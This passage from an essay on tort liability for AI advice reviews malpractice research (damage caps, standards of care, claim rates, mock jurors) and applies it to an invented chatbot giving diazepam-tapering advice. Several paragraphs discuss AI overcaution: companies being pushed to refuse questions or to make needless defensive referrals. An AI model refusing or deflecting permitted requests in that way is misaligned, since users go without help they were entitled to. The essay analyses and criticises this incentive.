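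Finally, the defendant may not have the money to pay damages. A company whose owners stand to lose only $1.5 million would skip the $2 million check even if every victim sued. Economists call such defendants judgment-proof. The largest AI developers could pay for many injuries, but smaller companies may not be able to. Shavell lists several responses, including minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and making a second party liable if it has some control over the first. A developer might have to pay for injuries caused by a small deployer that uses its model.

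Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. He concludes that compensation alone can't justify liability, because ordinary insurance compensates people more cheaply. This is a serious objection to keeping liability for AI advice if the threat of lawsuits doesn't improve the advice. The objection is weaker where victims have no insurance, and few people are insured against bad legal advice from a chatbot.

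### When the threat of paying is too strong

Suppose users gain $50 million a year from the diazepam answers, after paying for the service but before counting injuries. The company earns $5 million a year before the cost of the check and any damages. With the check, users and the company together gain $49 million a year, which is the combined $55 million less $2 million for the check and $4 million in remaining harm.

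If strict liability made the company pay for every injury, it would bear the whole $6 million, which is more than it earns, so it would withdraw a service worth having. Under negligence, it would pay $2 million for the check and keep offering the service, and users would bear the remaining $4 million of harm.

The result changes if fewer victims receive payment. The table gives the company's cheapest choice in each case, assuming that courts make no mistakes.

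| Share of injuries paid | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | Skips the check; pays $0.6 million in damages | Skips the check; pays $1 million in damages |
| One in two | Adds the check; pays $2 million | Adds the check; pays $4 million, including damages |
| All | Adds the check; pays $2 million | Withdraws, because staying would cost $6 million |

With these figures, strict liability drives the company out of the market only if the company pays compensation for more than three-quarters of injuries. If it pays for only one in ten, the danger is that neither rule will make it careful.

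The example also assumes that the company can't charge more. In Shavell's 1980 model, sellers pass the cost of strict liability on to their customers, and users who gain $50 million would surely pay another $1 million together to keep the service. But the company may have trouble collecting that money. Many people use chatbots for free, and a company that raised its price could lose users to a foreign competitor that American courts can't easily reach.

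### What is different about software

Doctors who discover that they have been tapering patients too quickly can correct their own practice, but other doctors may keep making the same mistake. An AI company can correct the answer for everyone who uses its service. If the assistant receives ten million diazepam questions a year, the $2 million check costs 20 cents per question. Spending $2 million to remove one kind of mistake would be unreasonable for a single doctor, but a company can easily be required to do so under the Hand formula. The advantage is smaller for models that people have downloaded, because the developer can't make them install the correction.

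A doctor who misreads a chart usually harms one patient, whereas a fault in a model can harm thousands before anyone notices. Because the same fault recurs, later injuries are easier to foresee, and lawyers can spread the cost of investigating it over many clients. But a single fault can produce more claims than a company can pay, and it is harder to insure against because insurers prefer risks that don't all cause losses at once.

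Careless advice should often be easier to prove when it comes from software. A patient and a doctor may remember a consultation differently, but a conversation with a chatbot usually leaves a transcript. Companies can search these transcripts for dangerous answers, and an insurer could ask for the results before setting a premium. But companies also have a reason not to search, because finding errors creates evidence that they knew about them. A court could counter this by treating a failure to search as negligence in itself. Causation would still be hard to prove, because the transcript doesn't show whether the user followed the advice or would have done the same thing without it.

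Personal deterrents, such as a doctor's fear of losing her licence, mostly disappear when the adviser is software. The company has a brand to protect, but bad answers about diazepam might do little damage to a product that people use mainly for writing emails. Deterrence therefore has to rely more on financial liability than it does with doctors.

A chatbot company that charges a flat subscription loses almost nothing by declining one question, whereas a doctor who turns a patient away loses a fee, and she can't simply abandon someone already in her care. Declining probably also protects the company from liability. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that some courts have found that a passer-by has no duty to rescue a stranger, and a company could argue that it likewise had no duty to answer.

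In the example, the company receives only $5 million of the $55 million in gains, so it has far too little reason to keep answering. If courts are unpredictable, refusing is the easiest way to avoid liability. But a user who gets no answer may stop taking diazepam overnight, which the check was meant to prevent, and her injury would not appear in any lawsuit. A rule that makes companies pay for bad answers but never for bad refusals will therefore push them to refuse too often, unless refusing loses them enough customers.

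### Three standards of care

Negligence also requires a standard to compare the defendant with. For AI, the main candidates are a reasonable professional, a reasonable AI system and a reasonable developer. The choice matters most for a system that is better than doctors on average but makes errors no doctor would. Suppose the assistant gives better diazepam tapering schedules than most family doctors, but occasionally treats a user's upcoming holiday as a deadline and shortens a ten-week taper to ten days.

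Under the professional standard, the court would compare the answer with what competent doctors advise, and the company would be liable for the holiday error. The company would therefore have good reason to check answers against clinical guidelines, pay doctors to review samples and refer difficult cases to a human. But because the standard follows customary practice, an assistant that copies doctors who taper slightly too fast is legally safer than one that improves on them. The company also gets no credit for the injuries it prevents by being better on average.

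Ryan Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, worried that the law discouraged automation even where it would save lives. He thought that suppliers of autonomous systems were probably strictly liable for the harm they caused, while the people those systems replaced were liable only for negligence. Choi is less sure that suppliers are strictly liable, because courts now decide most product liability cases by asking what was reasonable, and it is unclear whether a continually updated AI service is a product.

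Abbott illustrates this with cars. Suppose a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer causes one per billion. If each drives ten billion miles, 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer reduces this to 101, but replacing the human driver with a second computer reduces it to 20. Abbott concludes that once computers are safer than people, getting more of them into use can matter more than perfecting them. This partly reverses Shavell's point about taxis, since extra activity reduces harm when it replaces something more dangerous. The argument applies less neatly to advice, because many chatbot users would otherwise have asked a relative or nobody.

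Under Abbott's proposal, a supplier that proved its system was safer on average than people would be liable only for negligence. The court would judge what the system did and ignore how carefully the company had designed it. Abbott says that if diagnostic software outperformed doctors generally but was worse at spotting lung cancer, its supplier would probably still be liable if the software missed a cancer that a doctor should have found. The holiday error would be treated the same way.

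Once using a computer had become practical and affordable, Abbott would make the "reasonable computer" the standard for both people and machines. A doctor could then be negligent for missing something that software would have caught. The assistant would be compared with other AI systems, though Abbott leaves open whether to use the customary, the average or the safest one. The company would have a strong reason to keep up with its competitors. But if all the leading assistants mishandled holidays, an injured user might get no compensation, even though any doctor would have known better. Such shared errors are plausible because, as Choi observes, commercial developers use fairly similar methods.

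Proving that a system is safer on average would also be hard. Abbott accepts that suppliers would have an incentive to exaggerate and relies on injured people's lawyers to challenge their claims with real-world data. In his example, a carmaker predicts one death every 200 million miles but the actual rate is one every 50 million, so the carmaker is strictly liable again. Such data exist for cars because governments count road deaths, but nobody keeps a similar count of people who took too little diazepam because of a chatbot.

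Bryan Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, would judge the people who build the system by whether they chose suitable training data, tested the model properly and dealt with problems after release. The company would be liable for the holiday error if reasonable testing would have found it, or if the company had failed to act on complaints. It could not avoid liability just by calling the model unpredictable, because Choi thinks it is enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. But if the company had been careful, the first victims of a truly surprising error would bear their own losses.

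This standard rewards testing, monitoring and quick repairs, which cost unusually little per user when the adviser is software. Choi argues that AI testing can give courts fairly objective evidence of care. Developers commonly hold back part of their data from training and test the model on it. He also warns that models often do worse in real use than in tests, and that the quality of generated text is harder to measure than the accuracy of a classification.

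Courts would still have to decide whether to hold developers to ordinary reasonable care or, as with doctors, to the custom of their field. Choi thinks customary care suits work that requires a lot of judgement, sometimes goes wrong even when people do it well, and provides something society can't do without. In *AI Malpractice*, he thought AI development probably met the first two conditions but doubted that it met the third. For the time being, he therefore favoured strict liability, which American law once applied to aviation.

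That doubt is harder to maintain now that tens of millions of people a day ask ChatGPT health questions, although heavy use doesn't prove that they need it. In any case, Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that an activity shouldn't escape strict liability by becoming common. Choi himself gave negligence a larger role later in 2024, arguing in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that fault should be the default.

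The developer standard has a weakness that follows from Shavell's point about research. No court can say how many strange phrasings a reasonable company would have tried before it found the holiday error, so a company judged on its conduct can stop looking once it has done what a court is likely to expect. If it had to pay whenever its answer was worse than a competent doctor's, it would have a reason to keep looking for as long as the search prevented more harm than it cost. The professional standard is therefore the better deterrent against strange errors, provided that enough victims are paid, while the developer standard is less likely to drive a useful service off the market. If few victims are paid, that advantage of the developer standard matters little, because the company faces hardly any liability that could make it withdraw the service.

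Sharma (2025) thinks a new standard of care is unlikely to change AI development practices much unless engineers also have self-governing institutions and a professional culture, as doctors do. The invented example leaves out similar influences. A doctor's conscience and her colleagues' opinion of her can make her careful even when she is unlikely to be sued.

Treating AI advice as professional work would also affect who can sue. Choi explains that courts often reject ordinary negligence claims for purely financial losses, but that this restriction doesn't apply to malpractice. He adds that professionals can't exclude malpractice liability by contract. A user who was hospitalised after a bad answer about diazepam might therefore have a claim under ordinary negligence, while one who lost her savings by following bad pension advice might need the law to treat the company as a professional to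 have one.

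## What changes in malpractice law did to the quality of care

If the threat of being sued makes doctors more careful, patients should fare better where that threat is greater. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies from 1990 to 2019 that looked for this pattern, and most didn't find it. The table counts the results by outcome, and some studies appear in more than one row.

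| Outcome | Studies finding no association | Studies finding some evidence of one |
|---|---|---|
| Obstetric care, such as birth injuries | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction | 7 | 5 |

The reviewers concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care. Counting studies is only a rough guide, because a study too small to detect a real effect counts as much as a large one. The studies also differed too much to pool into a single estimate. Some measured liability by changes in state law, others by doctors' insurance premiums, the number of claims or the size of jury awards.

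*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020), an editorial published with the review, pointed out that 21 of the 37 studies used measures based on claims or insurance costs, which can rise because doctors are negligent. A county with several careless surgeons will have many lawsuits and many injured patients. Even if the lawsuits make those surgeons more careful, a researcher comparing counties may conclude that lawsuits have no effect on care or make it worse. Studies of changes in the law are less prone to this problem, because a new statute can alter the threat of lawsuits without any prior change in how doctors behave.

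### How researchers use changes in the law

Most of these natural experiments use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a state limits malpractice awards, and preventable injuries in its hospitals then rise from 20 to 23 per 1,000 patients. Over the same years, they rise from 18 to 19 per 1,000 in a similar state that didn't change its law. The rise in the second state suggests that 1 of the 3 extra injuries in the first would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the new law is 2 injuries per 1,000 patients.

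The method allows for the first state having more injuries to begin with, but it assumes that injuries in the two states would have followed parallel trends without the new law. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the trends were parallel before the law. That check can't rule out another change at the same time as the law, such as a rule that makes hospitals record injuries more fully.

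Researchers have studied damage caps more than any other malpractice reform. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) reports that nearly thirty states had capped damages for pain and suffering, which make up more than half of a typical malpractice award. California's limit was then $250,000 and Wisconsin's was $750,000. A cap doesn't change the definition of negligence, but it makes suing less worthwhile, especially for patients with no lost wages to claim, such as children and retired people. In theory, caps therefore make doctors less careful.

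### What happened after states capped damages

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found roughly what the theory predicts. It compared five states that adopted caps on damages between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that didn't. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed an earlier version for the online journal Jotwell in 2015, reported that preventable injuries to hospital patients rose by 10% to 15% after the caps. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not rise detectably. Zabinski and Black think that hospitals made more mistakes but few of the extra ones were fatal.

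They measured these injuries from hospital billing records, which miss many of them. They also acknowledged that something else might have changed in the five states. But the results were similar across states and kinds of injury, which makes a local coincidence less likely.

A 2008 study of births by Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod also found harm. Preventable complications and caesarean sections both became more common after states adopted caps, according to Courtemanche and Garuccio's 2026 review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* A caesarean often pays better than a vaginal birth, so fear of lawsuits may have been preventing some unnecessary operations. If doctors performed caesareans to protect themselves from lawsuits, we would expect caps to make the operation less common.

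Currie and MacLeod found the opposite for a reform of joint and several liability. Joint and several liability lets a patient who wins against both a hospital and a doctor collect the whole award from either of them, however small its share of the fault. When states limited the rule, complications fell. One explanation is that doctors could previously leave the hospital to pay, but after the reform had to pay their own share. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which birth outcomes improved after such limits, three with no detectable effect and none in which outcomes got worse.

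Other research on births makes the harm from caps less certain. Toshiaki Iizuka (2013) found that injuries rose after states capped punitive damages but not after they capped awards for pain and suffering, although the second kind of cap probably reduces liability more. Frakes and Jena add that Currie and MacLeod's result comes from a handful of states, because they relied mostly on data from the 1990s, when few states changed their caps. Cano-Urbina and Montanera (2023) found that caps reduced caesareans among women who had received timely prenatal care and increased them among women who had received it late or not at all, so an average over all births could hide both effects.

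Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and conclude that caps reduce doctors' malpractice risk, increase the supply of doctors and don't generally worsen patients' outcomes. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the work, and hospitals have an interest in caps, though the review sets out its evidence study by study. Courtemanche and Garuccio seem too confident about outcomes. Outside obstetrics, many of the studies they list measured deaths from heart disease, deaths after any hospital admission or similarly broad outcomes. The two that looked most directly at injuries from treatment, Zabinski and Black's and a 2012 study by Anca Cotet, both found that caps did harm. Cotet found more deaths from medical and surgical complications.

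### Care that protects the doctor

Liability can also change care without improving it. Defensive medicine is care that doctors give, or withhold, mainly to avoid being sued. A doctor might scan a patient with an ordinary headache for fear of being sued over a missed tumour. If caps on damages reduce that fear, they should also reduce scanning.

Changes in malpractice law have not consistently changed the quality of care. Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black (2019) studied how caps on malpractice damages affected the treatment of patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that, in this study, caps led to fewer heart bypasses and stents but higher spending on imaging and laboratory tests, with no detectable change in deaths after a hospital stay. The increase in spending surprised Moghtaderi and his colleagues. They suggested that doctors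 who feel safer from lawsuits may be more comfortable with uncertain cases, which could lead them to either cheaper or more expensive treatment.

Studies of individual states also found little change in testing. Georgia, South Carolina and Texas went further than a cap by making emergency doctors liable only for gross negligence, yet Waxman and colleagues (2014) found no detectable effect on diagnostic tests. Ellenbogen and colleagues found none after North Carolina and Tennessee capped damages in 2011. But Panthöfer (2022) found that caps reduced antibiotic prescriptions without increasing hospital admissions for conditions that antibiotics would have prevented, which fits the usual account of defensive medicine better than the testing results do.

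The US military offers a more drastic comparison, because active-duty personnel can't sue over treatment by military doctors on a base. Their families can sue over treatment in the same hospital, and both groups can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these rules in *Defensive Medicine* to estimate how removing liability affects care.

They used difference-in-differences to compare places instead of years. Suppose treating an active-duty patient costs $9,000 on a base and $10,000 in a civilian hospital, while treating a family member costs $9,500 on a base and $10,000 in a civilian hospital. Family members can sue in both places, so immunity doesn't explain their $500 difference. Subtracting that from the $1,000 difference for active-duty patients leaves $500, or 5% of the civilian cost, as the estimated effect of immunity.

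These figures are invented, but Frakes and Gruber's estimate for spending was also about 5%. They used records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. The spending estimate was similar when the researchers looked at closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

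Frakes and Gruber found no sign that patients without a right to sue did worse on measures such as deaths and readmissions. They called their evidence suggestive. Active-duty patients tend to be young and healthy and seldom die in hospital, so the study could have missed a modest loss of quality. Military doctors are also more likely to earn a salary than other American doctors, who often make money from extra tests.

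Military doctors don't pay malpractice awards themselves, because the federal government is the defendant when a family member sues over treatment on a base. The doctors still did more for patients who could sue, so liability can affect how employees work even when their employer pays.

### "Pressure to do what?"

Frakes and Jena think that researchers studying damage caps write about the "pressure" of malpractice liability but seldom ask an important question, "pressure to do what?" Courts usually judge doctors by the customs of their profession, so the law mostly pushes them to do what other doctors already do. Frakes and Jena compare a damage cap to a change in the fine for speeding, and a new standard of care to a change in the speed limit.

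In Frakes and Jena's model, a precaution such as a follow-up test costs the doctor C. Its benefit to the patient, B(s), rises with s, a score between 0 and 1 for how complicated her condition is. Doctors should therefore take the precaution for every patient whose score is above the point where B(s) equals C. Frakes and Jena assume that doctors underestimate the benefit and so set their cut-off too high.

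Suppose, using invented figures, that the test costs $100 and its true benefit is $200 multiplied by the score, so every patient who scores above 0.5 should have it. But doctors believe the benefit is only $125 multiplied by the score, so they test only patients who score above 0.8. If scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1, half of patients need the test but only a fifth get it.

Since all the doctors make the same mistake, a cutoff of 0.8 for testing is the custom, and the courts adopt it as the standard of care. A patient who scores 0.6 goes without a test worth $120 to her, and she can't win a malpractice case because other doctors wouldn't have tested her either. Capping damages doesn't change her care, because her doctor wasn't liable even without the cap.

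Uncertainty about the courts gives doctors a small incentive to test more. A doctor might test a patient who scores 0.79 in case a judge or jury gets the custom wrong. She believes the test is worth $98.75, so she expects to waste only $1.25. She thinks testing the patient who scores 0.6 would waste $25, so she wouldn't do it unless a mistake by the court was much more likely. A cap could reduce this small amount of extra care.

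Now suppose courts start to require the test for every patient who scores above 0.5. The doctor owes $120 if she doesn't test the patient who scores 0.6. She still thinks the test wastes $25, but she gives it, and she would do so even if a cap halved the damages to $60. In this model, care depends much more on the standard than on the size of the award, as long as the expected payment is large enough to change her decision.

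### When states changed the standard

Frakes and Jena could test this using the move from local to national standards of care. Most states made this change, beginning largely in the 1960s, about 16 of them during the period that the 2015 version of the study covers. The change raised the standard for doctors in states where care had been worse than the national average, and arguably lowered it where care had been better.

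The next table shows the estimated percentage change in four measures of poor care, taken from the simplest comparisons in the 2015 version. A negative number means care improved. Avoidable admissions are those that good earlier care usually prevents, such as admissions for a ruptured appendix. Maternal trauma means severe tearing during childbirth.

| Measure | National standard, states with initially worse care | National standard, states with initially better care | Damage cap |
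|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | −7.6 | +5.2 | +0.8 |
| Avoidable admissions | −54.5 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Maternal trauma | −39.6 | +5.0 | −7.8 |
| Preventable delivery complications | −40.3 | +11 | −4.9 |

Raising the standard was followed by large improvements, while lowering it had small effects that were mostly indistinguishable from zero. Damage caps also had little effect. The table uses Frakes and Jena's method of treating changes in logarithms as percentages, which exaggerates large falls. The 54.5 in the table represents a fall of about 42%, which is still very large for a change in a legal rule.

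States with unusually bad results often improve without any change in the law, because their bad results were partly due to chance. Frakes and Jena looked at the years before each reform and found no sign that the gap was already closing. If chance explained the whole pattern, states with unusually good results should have got worse by similar amounts, and they didn't.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the 2014 version of the paper, Frakes and Jena's simplest estimate for maternal trauma was 12.6%, less than a third of the figure they gave a year later. The improvement in avoidable admissions shrank to between 26% and 35%, in their own units, when they gave more weight to states whose choice of standard was hard to predict. The estimates for deaths and maternal trauma were no longer statistically significant when they allowed each state its own long-term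 trend. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016), the published version, says only that quality "may improve" when the law sets a higher standard.

Fear of lawsuits may not be the main reason for the improvement. In the invented example, if only one patient in ten received payment, skipping the test for the patient who scores 0.6 would cost the doctor $12 on average, and she would rather risk that than waste $25. Frakes and Jena suggest that a new standard might also inform doctors about better treatment. This would explain why care didn't get much worse where the law became less demanding, since doctors who have learned a better method have little reason to abandon it. Frakes and Jena couldn't separate this explanation from fear of liability.

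A national standard can also delay doctors' adoption of new practices. Mushinski and Zahran (2026) studied vaginal births after an earlier caesarean, using US birth records from 1990 to 2002, a period in which the main professional body for obstetricians changed its guidance. According to Healthcare Economist's *How does the legal system impact physician adoption of new medical innovations?*, doctors under a national standard were less likely to adopt a new practice before the profession had accepted it and more likely to adopt it afterwards. A local standard gave them more freedom to act on new information early. So a standard based on national custom may bring poor doctors up to the average while discouraging the best ones from moving ahead of it.

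### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Many things besides a doctor's care affect whether a patient dies, including poverty, smoking and how soon she reaches a hospital. A surgeon who becomes slightly careless may also cause more infections long before she causes a noticeable number of deaths. This could explain why Zabinski and Black found more injuries after damage caps, while most studies of mortality found no effect.

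The number of deaths also varies by chance. Frakes and Jena's data on deaths contained an average of 424 relevant patients per state per year, of whom about 8%, or around 34, died. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about a sixth, so researchers can detect small effects only by combining many states and years. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that a study that finds no effect may show that there was none, or may be too imprecise to detect one, and that deciding which is often a matter of judgement.

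The cap studies are decent evidence about caps but much weaker evidence about abolishing liability, because caps remove only part of an award. In the simplest comparisons in their 2014 version, Frakes and Jena could rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that caps increased their hospital and obstetric measures of poor care by more than about 7%. When they estimated the effect of removing awards entirely, they could not rule out increases of up to 17% in hospital deaths and 33% in maternal trauma.

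Researchers disagree about how much caps reduce the threat of a lawsuit. One study that Frakes and Jena cite found about 29% fewer claims after a cap, but others found no consistent reduction. Frakes and Jena's hospital data end in 2005, so they could hardly have detected the gradual decline in safety that Zabinski and Black found after the caps of 2003 to 2005. But they had many years of data after the caps of the 1980s, which showed no large decline.

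Newer statistical work has exposed another weakness in studies of states that changed their laws at different times. Wyoming adopted the national standard in 1981 and South Dakota in 1988, so Wyoming's later results are part of the comparison for South Dakota. If Wyoming's doctors were still improving because of their own reform, the method would wrongly subtract that improvement from South Dakota's. Courtemanche and Garuccio say few studies of malpractice reform have corrected for this. The error could have biased Frakes and Jena's results on standards, as well as many results on caps.

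More fundamentally, Sage and Underhill suggest that doctors may not notice the legal changes that researchers study. Doctors often don't fully understand their state's law and learn about liability from rumours and anecdotes. Lawsuits are also only loosely related to actual negligence. If doctors think that lawsuits are more or less random, a cap on damages or a higher award gives them little reason to change how they treat patients.

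Modest changes in the amount that negligent doctors or their insurers pay seem to have little effect on death rates, but they may have a larger effect on injuries that patients survive. Changing what the law expects of doctors seems to have a stronger effect, but the evidence comes mainly from one team's analysis of one kind of reform. Michael Frakes, a member of that team, is also an author of the military study and the JAMA review, so the three sources are not independent.

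### What could carry over to AI companies

The most useful finding for AI is probably that the effect of liability depends on what the standard requires. Frakes and Jena's model suggests that if courts judged chatbot companies by the customs of the AI industry, liability would mostly reinforce existing practice. Suppose that no company checked its answers about drug doses against clinical guidance. Under a customary standard, even very large awards would give none of them a reason to start, but a court that required the check would give them one.

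The improvements Frakes and Jena found may not fully carry over to AI, though. If national standards worked partly by teaching doctors about better treatment, an AI company has less to learn from the law. The clinical guidelines are already available to its staff and models, but the company would need a financial reason to apply them.

Damage caps have weak effects partly because insurers pay most awards against doctors and usually don't adjust premiums to a doctor's own record. A change in awards would more directly affect an AI company that pays its own claims. Conscience and professional pride also keep doctors careful, although Sage and Underhill warn that the threat of a lawsuit can crowd out such motives. So even if doctors stay careful after their state caps damages, a company might not if a legislature gave it immunity.

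Most of the studies concern doctors who bought their own insurance, an arrangement that is becoming less common. Mello and colleagues, like Sage and Underhill, favour enterprise liability, which makes the hospital primarily responsible for malpractice inside it. They reason that organisations cause many medical errors and are better placed to prevent them. This approach would fit AI companies, because they decide how much to test a model and when to withdraw it. But the studies in the review were not designed to test enterprise liability. The military results support it only in part, since employees there responded to liability by ordering more tests, which had no detectable benefit for patients.

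AI companies could practise their own version of defensive medicine. A chatbot might tell a user to see a doctor about a harmless symptom, much as a doctor might order an unnecessary scan. This advice costs the company almost nothing, while the user pays for the appointment or goes without an answer. The 22% difference in military testing can't predict how often a chatbot would do this, because doctors and hospitals face very different costs from AI companies. It is still reasonable to expect more referrals if companies become liable, but not all of them would improve safety.

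The results on joint and several liability bear on how to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. Suppose a small company offers a medication app built on a large developer's model and removes a safety check to save money. If injured users can collect everything from the developer, they are more likely to be compensated, but the small company has less reason to restore the check. The studies of births suggest that such a rule could reduce care in practice. A legislature could let users collect from either company and then let the developer recover the deployer's share, although the developer would recover nothing if the deployer had no money.

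All of these studies are about medicine, and their findings are harder to extend to legal advice. Hospitals record deaths, infections and readmissions in similar ways, which lets researchers compare thousands of patients. Court records show who won a case but not whether the loser had bad advice or would have lost anyway. A tenant whose lawyer, or chatbot, wrongly tells her that she has no defence may move out before there is any court record.

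## Which errors lead to payment: reviews of claims and experiments with mock jurors

Deterrence works only if liability follows error, and many doctors believe it doesn't. Researchers have tested this belief by comparing hospital records and insurers' files with independent judgements of fault. Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers studying AI have used members of the public as mock jurors in invented cases.

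### Most negligent injuries never become claims

*Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) reports results from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital care in New York State in 1984. The researchers drew a random sample of 31,429 patient records from 51 hospitals. Nurses and records analysts screened the records and flagged roughly 7,700, each of which two doctors read independently. The doctors looked for injuries that treatment had caused and that prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. They then judged whether the care had fallen below the standard expected of doctors in that community.

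Treatment injured 3.7% of patients, and the doctors attributed 27.6% of those injuries to negligence, so negligence injured about one patient in a hundred. The researchers estimated that negligence caused 27,179 injuries across the state in a year, including 6,895 deaths.

Very few of these patients sought compensation. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, matched the records with malpractice claims from across New York State. Of the 280 patients in the sample with negligent injuries, 8 had filed a claim, or 1.5% after weighting to represent the state. The state had one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries, but that ratio overstates how often negligently injured patients filed claims, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients whose injuries the doctors did not consider negligent.

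Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the exercise with 14,700 records from 1992. They found 161 negligent injuries, and 97% of the patients who suffered them did not sue. Eighteen patients in the sample filed claims, but the reviewers saw negligence in only four of those cases. In Colorado, negligently injured patients who didn't claim were more likely than claimants to be over 75, to have minor injuries and to rely on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. American malpractice lawyers usually work for a share of the award, which tends to be small when the client has no wages to lose.

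The evidence that most victims don't claim is stronger than the evidence that most claims are baseless. Baker (2005), in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, notes that other research methods confirm the low rate of claiming, but the finding about baseless claims rests on very few cases. The New York reviewers also found negligence hard to judge. They agreed about it in 93% of records, but negligence is so rare that two people who nearly always answered "no" would agree about as often. Their kappa score was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

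### How well the system sorts the claims it receives

Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) sampled claims rather than patients in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*. Doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers, spending an average of 1.6 hours on each, and judged whether a medical error had caused the injury. They found no injury in 3% of the claims and an injury but no error in about 37%.

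Most claims ended as they should have. Patients received compensation in 73% of the claims that involved an error, while 72% of the claims with an injury but no error went unpaid. The chance of payment rose steadily with the strength of the evidence, from 19% where reviewers saw little or no sign of error to 84% where they were virtually certain of one. Wrong outcomes hurt patients more often than they helped them, since 16% of all claims involved an error but brought no payment, while 10% brought payment without an error. However, the reviewers knew how each claim had ended, which may have made the system look more accurate than it was.

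*Relation between negligent adverse events and the outcomes of medical-malpractice litigation* (Brennan, Sox and Burstin, 1996), an earlier study, followed the New York claims for ten years and had less encouraging results. Patients won 5 of the 9 cases that involved negligence, but also 10 of the 24 in which treatment had caused no injury. The severity of the patient's disability predicted the outcome better than negligence did. Nine cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, so the 2006 study is a better guide.

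Sorting claims is slow and expensive. In the 2006 sample, the average claim closed five years after the injury, and administration cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation. This figure includes the insurers' defence costs and an assumed 35% fee for the patient's lawyer. The fee comes out of the compensation, so patients kept about 65 cents of each dollar, and administration cost about 84 cents for every dollar they kept. Getting rid of baseless claims would save little, since claims that involved errors accounted for 78% of the administrative costs.

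### Why fairly accurate sorting still deters weakly

Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, compare malpractice claims to a screening test for a rare disease. Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms, because healthy people vastly outnumber sick ones. Patients with a negligent injury are more than 20 times as likely to file a claim as patients without one, but most claims come from patients without one because there are so many more of them.

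The Utah and Colorado figures show how little a hospital reduces claims by becoming safer. Of the 161 patients with negligent injuries, 4 filed claims, or 2.5%. Of the other 14,500 or so, 14 filed claims, or 0.1%. If the hospitals had prevented half of the negligent injuries, the number of claims would have fallen only from 18 to about 16, and chance alone could easily cause a bigger change from one year to the next.

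If 2.5% of negligently injured patients file claims and about three-quarters of those succeed, fewer than one negligent injury in 50 leads to payment. In the invented diazepam example, the company added its $2 million safety check only once more than a third of negligent injuries led to payment. This comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because patients with serious injuries claim more often (3.8% of the time in Utah and Colorado) and win larger sums. But successful claimants don't always recover their full losses. Issues in Science and Technology's *From Medical Malpractice to Quality Assurance* cites research in which claimants received about half of their monetary losses on average, counting those who received nothing. Such low expected payments make it less surprising that capping damages had little effect on many measures of care.

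### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

AI could change which errors lead to payment even when a human doctor is the defendant. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital used an AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected its advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

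In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 members of the American public, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury. The table gives the average ratings, and a higher number means the doctor is less likely to be liable.

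| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI raised the American rating by 1.2 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.7. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the gap between accepting and rejecting the advice was 1.14 standard deviations, a large effect. By 2023, the increases among Americans were only 0.4 and 0.3 points. The German doctors were more lenient than either public and gave about the same rating for accepting the AI's advice whether or not it recommended the standard dose.

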